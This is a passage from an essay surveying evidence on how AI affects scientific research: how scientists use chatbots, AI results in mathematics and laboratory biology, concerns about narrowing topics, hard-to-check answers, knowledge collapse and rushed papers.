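Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. Reading bears most directly on the burden of knowledge, but message counts don't show whether scientists were reading outside their own field. Scientists looking for a research direction often asked the AI to propose one, but once they had a specific question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. They followed up on about a third of its answers,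 more often when the task required more expertise. Of the scientists surveyed, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but people who sign up for such a plan are likely to be optimistic about AI.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) examined 207,000 research sessions with the company's AI. Data analysis accounted for about a third of ordinary sessions and nearly half of those in Claude Code, its programming tool, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). But the scientists Anthropic surveyed considered ideas and data gathering more important to their results. Scientists hardly used Claude for the tasks AI is least able to do, which include most physical tasks, according to a Korean summary by the developer community PyTorchKR (2026).

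Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, claimed in the widely cited paper *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024) that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more new materials when they had an AI tool. MIT disowned the paper in May 2025, saying that it had no confidence in the data or the findings, so the result does not count as evidence.

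### Discoveries in mathematics

In 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei why language models, which had memorized so much of what people know, had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that a cure for one illness might work for another with the same symptom. His question also challenges the idea that AI can relieve the burden of knowledge. If narrow expertise is what stops people from combining ideas, a system without that limit should have found many new combinations.

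AI models have made discoveries, especially in mathematics, one of the fields where Jones expected the largest gains. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong author djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples, which can be easier to find than proofs of general statements, made up only a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

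This sixteenfold increase over the record pace is a much more abrupt change than anything in the data on teams and fields. It overstates how much mathematics as a whole has sped up, because AI companies have good reason to target famous problems, which are limited in number. Even so, an increase this large is hard to explain without AI.

Many of the results needed little human guidance. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.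 That rate would be far too low for a human mathematician, who may spend years on one problem, but it is excellent for a model that can attempt thousands, provided that someone or something can pick out the successes.

The most famous result, which involved more collaboration, is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it in November 2026. Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of code for Lean, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Lean's own community certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). A version of 76,000 lines followed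 within the week, and Michael Rubinstein (November 2026) confirmed that one as well, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, though these checks don't establish how well anyone understands the proof.

The models of 2023 already had far more knowledge than any person, so knowledge was probably not what was missing when Patel asked his question. Since then, models have become better at reasoning through long arguments, trying many approaches and using tools to check the results. Broad knowledge seems to lead to discoveries only when a system can also do these things.

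A shortage of knowledge, the obstacle Jones describes, is unlikely to be the only reason the problems on djbinder's list stayed open, because specialists who knew the relevant literature very well had failed to solve them. AI may have helped at least as much with fishing out, by solving the hard problems that were left. But when a model solves a problem from a single prompt, its user also gets the answer without the years of training needed to reach that part of the frontier.

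Mathematics also has an advantage over most sciences. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) points out that in mathematics and parts of theoretical computer science, the entire process, from search to decisive check, can take place inside a computer. Formal rules determine whether a proof is right. But Hall notes that someone has to make a predicted protein and test it in a living system to find out whether it does what a model says. Patel's own example, a cure for one illness that might work for another, also requires this slower kind of testing.

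### Discoveries in the laboratory

FutureHouse, a non-profit research organization in San Francisco, builds AI agents, systems that carry out tasks of many steps by themselves, using tools such as search and code. In 2025, its system Robin searched for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature, proposed experiments and analysed the results, while people did the laboratory work. It picked out ripasudil, a drug that doctors already use for glaucoma. Ghareeb and colleagues (2025) report in *Robin* that the drug made retinal cells in a dish better at clearing away debris. Robin found this new use by connecting separate pieces of knowledge, but a result in cells is still a long way from a treatment.

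Edison Scientific, a company that grew out of FutureHouse, followed with a more ambitious system called Kosmos. Given a dataset and a goal, Kosmos works for up to 12 hours, reads about 1,500 papers, runs its own analyses and writes a report. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener and colleagues (2025) asked outside scientists to check 102 statements from the system's reports, and the scientists judged 79% of them accurate. Accuracy was about 86% for statements based on data analysis and 82% for those drawn from the literature, but only 58% for those that combined evidence into an interpretation. So Kosmos was least reliable at combining evidence, which is where a system with broad knowledge ought to help most. These figures are a year old, and newer models may do better. Three of the seven discoveries the paper describes matched findings that human scientists had already made but Kosmos had not seen, which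 is a useful check on the method.

A more recent case shows how hard it can be to say what an AI discovered. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. A month later, nobody yet knew what the new system did, and finding out will take experiments. CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it essentially the same finding as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery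 on its own?* (*The New York Times*, September 2026) reported Anthropic's statement that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them.

Automating those experiments is difficult. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories can so far handle only a limited range of work, mostly in chemistry, and that anything involving animals is much harder. The laboratories can also be extremely expensive.

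New drugs must also go through clinical trials, which AI has done little to shorten. Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is among the most advanced drugs developed with AI. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the target protein and design the molecule, and announced the drug candidate in February 2021, after less than 18 months of work. The first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that usually comes before approval, did not receive a dose until September 2026. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (September 2026), the company says the lead investigator expects approval in another three to four years if all goes well. Patients could then get the drug around 2030, about nine years after AI finished designing it.

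## Does AI create new burdens and dependence?

AI can give researchers answers that once took years of training to reach, but researchers without that training depend on the AI being right. Critics fear that this dependence will crowd researchers into the same topics, produce results that nobody understands or can check, and give researchers less reason to learn a field properly.

### Crowding into the same topics

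The main evidence of narrowing comes from Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* later accepted. They trained a language model to recognize from a paper's title and abstract whether the research used AI, then applied it to 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. The model identified about 311,000 papers that used AI, or 0.75%. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations.

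As a group, though, the AI papers covered a narrower range of content. Hao and colleagues placed papers in an abstract space where those with similar content lie close together, then measured how far samples of AI papers and other papers stretched across it. The AI samples covered 4.63% less. Papers citing the same earlier work also cited each other 22% less often when that work used AI, a pattern Hao and colleagues call "lonely crowds".

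The 4.63% and 22% figures both compare AI papers with other papers. They don't show that science as a whole has shrunk, or that scientists talk to each other less, by those amounts. Since fewer than one paper in a hundred used AI, even a much larger gap would hardly have changed the range of science as a whole. Papers that share a technique also share vocabulary, which may make them look more alike than their subjects are. The study also can't establish that AI caused the difference.

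Its most useful finding may be that researchers' use of AI depended on how much data was available, and hardly at all on a topic's popularity or funding. Questions with little data, such as how natural phenomena began, could therefore get less attention. The sociologist Harry Collins, in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, sees a similar limit in BACON, a 1980s program that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. BACON found a pattern in data that already fitted the laws, whereas astronomers had to collect observations and separate them from noise.

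This narrowing can occur even though individual scientists have published in more fields since 2022. If every biologist takes up the same methods from engineering, each becomes broader while biologists as a group become more alike. But Zheng and colleagues also found that papers in major fields were spread more evenly across some 3,000 topics after 2022, and that scientists who published outside their own field did so in a wider range of fields. Those findings are harder to reconcile with general narrowing.

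The two studies mostly concern different kinds of AI. Until 2022, most of the AI in Hao and colleagues' data was machine learning that needs a large dataset, such as image recognition. Zheng and colleagues compare the years before and after the release of ChatGPT, which let scientists use a language model to read about an unfamiliar subject without having a dataset. Few abstracts mention that kind of help, so Hao and colleagues' method would miss most of it. Their early results for generative AI are in the same direction as their results for older AI, but cover only papers that mention AI openly.

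In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 39 million papers in medicine and social science and found that the range of medical research widened after ChatGPT's release and then contracted. They also had 26 AI models propose hypotheses based on recent preprints. Chat models without a reasoning step tended to propose the same hypotheses, while reasoning models proposed a wider range. But every model was less likely than human scientists to propose that something has no effect. Published abstracts have also reported fewer such null results since 2022, reversing a decade of improvement. The timing suggests that AI may have contributed to these changes, but other things changed in those years, and most of the models tested were of the older, non-reasoning kind.

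Different tools may reduce the problem. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, simulated research teams making a series of linked choices, such as which animal to test a drug on and which software to analyse the results with. An AI that gave every team the same advice helped only if the research problem split into fairly separate parts and teams used the AI in moderation. Otherwise the teams settled too early on similar strategies. Advice tailored to each team's other choices preserved more variety and helped in more cases. A researcher who describes their own project to a chatbot gets advice closer to the tailored kind, though millions of people using the same few models may still miss the same things.

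### Predictions without explanations

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (*Nature*, 2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett argue that AI can make scientists think they understand more than they do. People often make this mistake without AI; many believe they know how a zip works until someone asks them to explain it. As *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) puts the argument, researchers who use AI may no longer run into the difficulties that would have revealed gaps in their knowledge.

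Messeri and Crockett also describe an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which scientists think they are considering every plausible hypothesis when they are considering only those their tools can test. A third illusion is that AI has no point of view, when its training data and designers have given it one. Crockett told Scientific American about a study that claimed to predict whether a paper's results would replicate based only on the paper's wording. This seemed technically implausible to Crockett.

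The paper argues that this is a risk but does not measure how often it happens. Scientists relied on things they did not understand long before AI. A biologist who relies on a statistician, for example, may overestimate how well they understand the statistics. Whether AI makes this worse is an open question. A scientist can ask a language model for more explanation than most colleagues would have the patience to give, but the explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer.

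Philosophers disagree about whether a model can provide scientific understanding if nobody can follow how it works. Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), argues that it can if enough independent evidence connects the model to the thing it describes. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to skin cancer, so a network that recognizes melanoma in photographs can add to their understanding. A network built to infer people's sexual orientation from their faces can't, even if it predicts well, because there is no comparable evidence about why it works.

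Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (2022) that this holds only for a weak kind of understanding. An opaque network may show that two things are related, but to explain why, scientists would need to know more about how the network gets from one to the other.

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023), Eamon Duede argues that opacity does little harm when scientists use a model to find an idea and then justify the idea in some other way. For example, mathematicians trained a network to predict one property of a knot from others, looked at which inputs mattered most, and used this to formulate a conjecture, which they then proved themselves. Duede's distinction between finding an idea and justifying it seems the most useful one for everyday research. A biologist can test a protein shape predicted by AlphaFold in the laboratory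 and use it to design a drug, without learning why the protein folds that way. A biologist who wants to know why proteins fold would still have most of the work to do.

Good predictions may even delay a better explanation. In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warn that AI could prolong scientists' reliance on flawed theories. Epicycles are a precedent, since they predicted the planets' positions well enough for astronomers to keep an Earth-centred system for centuries.

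### Answers that are hard to check

Jones, an economist, points out that he can discuss quantum mechanics with ChatGPT and feel that he is learning something, but can't easily tell whether what he is learning is true. A mistake can also do far more damage in research than in an exam, where 98% is an excellent score. If a project has 50 steps that must all be right, and AI gets each one right 98% of the time independently, the whole project succeeds only about 36% of the time.

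A researcher who uses AI to avoid learning a field may still need that learning to check the answer. But checking is often easier than discovering. A chemist can try a suggested reaction, and a programmer can run a test. Asking a specialist to check one result also takes less of their time than a full collaboration. Errors are harder to catch when they look like success. Kapoor and Narayanan have collected more than 600 papers affected by errors in the use of machine learning, often because information about the answers had leaked into the training data, which made the model appear to predict much better than it could.

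Reviewers can also no longer rely on complex writing as a sign of quality. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that more complex writing went with higher quality in manuscripts written without AI, but with lower quality in those written with it. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) models this kind of problem in peer review. In its model, the effort needed to produce a paper helps screen out weak researchers, and when AI reduces that effort, weak researchers can more easily imitate strong ones.

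STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has already changed its rules. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its program committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may now submit at most five papers. The conference makes submissions public under their authors' names and requires a video for each in which an author explains the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI. The previous two conferences drew about 800 submissions each, and the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026. A video won't prove that the author understands every step, but it is harder to fake than a well-written introduction, and it also helps readers.

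In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean can check proofs, as it did for the Riemann hypothesis. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means, but they no longer have to follow every step to know that the theorem is true. This checking doesn't teach them the idea behind the proof, and even the shortened version of the Riemann proof would fill about 1,900 pages at 40 lines per page.

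Mathematicians cared about this difference long before AI could prove theorems. William Thurston wrote in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the controversy over the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem was less about whether the theorem was true than about people's desire to understand the proof. Terence Tao, who now works with Lean, described in *There's More to Mathematics Than Rigour and Proofs* (2007) how mathematicians first learn to be rigorous and later return to working largely by intuition, which they can make rigorous when necessary. Lean can check that a proof is rigorous without giving anyone the intuition behind it. Somebody can still develop that intuition afterwards, perhaps with AI's help, and a proof known to be correct is a much better place to start than an open problem.

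### Reasons to keep learning

If AI gives good answers, people may study less, and everyone else may then have less to learn from. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this idea formally in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In the model, a good decision takes two kinds of knowledge. An investor, for example, needs general knowledge about stocks and bonds, and specific knowledge about their own income, plans and tolerance for risk. Studying provides both. The general knowledge also adds a little to what the whole community knows, but people ignore that benefit to others when they decide how hard to study.

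Suppose an AI agent gives excellent personal advice. People study less, and each of them is better off at first. But they no longer replenish the community's general knowledge, which reduces the benefit of studying, so they study even less. If the AI is accurate enough and people cut back their effort enough in response, general knowledge eventually falls to zero. Acemoglu and colleagues call this "knowledge collapse". In their model, making AI more accurate can leave people worse off in the long run, whereas better ways of pooling what people learn always help. A policy summary from the MIT Stone Center recommends a temporary moratorium on AI agents, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy.

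*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that the collapse depends on how strongly people's effort responds to AI, which nobody has measured, and that the model assumes AI can't produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues partly address the second objection in an extension where AI generates some general knowledge, so a collapse leaves some of it instead of none. Hollis Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, points out that the model has no overlapping generations, so there are no older people to pass on what they know.

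The model also fits investors better than scientists. An investor gains little from teaching strangers about bonds, but scientists get jobs and prizes for adding to general knowledge. AI also now produces general knowledge in mathematics, as proofs that anyone can use. The risk in research is probably greater for what scientists learn on the job and rarely publish, such as how to tell when an instrument is giving bad readings.

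No good direct evidence yet shows that AI is making researchers less skilled. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a fall in activity on the programming forum Stack Overflow as people turned to AI for help, and a study in which people who wrote with ChatGPT remembered their own arguments less well. The closest evidence about experts comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterward. The study was observational, and spotting growths is a narrower skill than doing research, but the result shows that the concern is reasonable.

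Young researchers could also lose places to learn. Hao and colleagues found that teams using AI averaged 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 in other teams, while the number of established scientists fell much less. But juniors who used AI were more likely to go on to lead projects, and did so after about 7.3 years instead of 8.7. AI may help people reach the frontier sooner, or ambitious juniors may just have taken it up first.

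### More papers, less polish

*The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (Duede, Gross and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI will often lead researchers to do less careful work, even though it might save them time. Its model comes from the study of how animals look for food. An animal leaves a bush once it would do better, on average, by moving on to the next. Similarly, researchers stop improving a paper once their time would be worth more on another project.

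Each project in the model begins with a discovery phase of length s, after which the researcher knows how valuable it is. They can drop it or write it up, which takes some required work, a, such as making figures. Then they may spend extra time, b, on further experiments or better analysis. They choose which projects to pursue, and how long to spend on each, to maximize

average value per project / average time per project

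If AI shortens discovery or required work, researchers' time becomes more valuable, so they spend less of it improving each paper. Faster discovery also makes them pickier about which projects to write up, while faster required work makes them less picky. Papers become more thorough only when AI speeds up the work of improving them.

An example with invented numbers shows how large these effects could be. Suppose all projects are equally promising and b months of improvement capture b/(b + 1) of a project's potential value. The best b is then the square root of s + a. In the last row of the table, AI makes the improvements four times as fast.

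| | Discovery and required work | Improvement | Potential value captured | Papers a year | Total value a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 9 months | 3 months | 75% | 1 | 0.75 |
| Faster discovery and required work | 4 months | 2 months | 67% | 2 | 1.33 |
| Faster improvement | 9 months | 1.5 months | 86% | 1.14 | 0.98 |

In the model, speeding up both discovery and required work makes each paper worse but raises total value by 78%. The economist Joshua Gans gives roughly this reply in a Chinese news report by Li Huiyu (2026), arguing that more science may justify less polishing. Researchers also remain free to refine a project. The model supports him on this point if a paper's value to its author matches its value to science.

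Gans spent a year trying to produce papers quickly with as little human input as possible. According to a summary of his *Reflections on Vibe Researching*, he concluded that the experiment had failed on quality, and he now recommends waiting at least a month before posting a paper. Duede and colleagues assume that AI adds no errors, so the real loss of quality could be larger than their model predicts. James Evans, a co-author of the Hao study who edits two journals, says in Li's report that submissions have increased about ninefold and that over 90% of them are AI-generated "slop".

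More papers are also of little use if nobody has time to read them. In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the number of papers has grown far faster than progress has, so producing them faster won't help much. They compare this to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay. They wrote in July 2025, before AI settled many of the best-known open problems in mathematics, and those results are progress, not just extra papers. The comparison is more convincing in fields where it takes years to find out whether a paper is right.

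Duede and colleagues treat scientists' incentives as fixed, but universities could change them. Bergstrom says he would judge candidates for tenure on their five best papers and ignore how many they have published, which would remove much of the reason to rush out more papers. Lance Fortnow reports in *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026) that some theoretical computer scientists want to go further. They have urged hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them.
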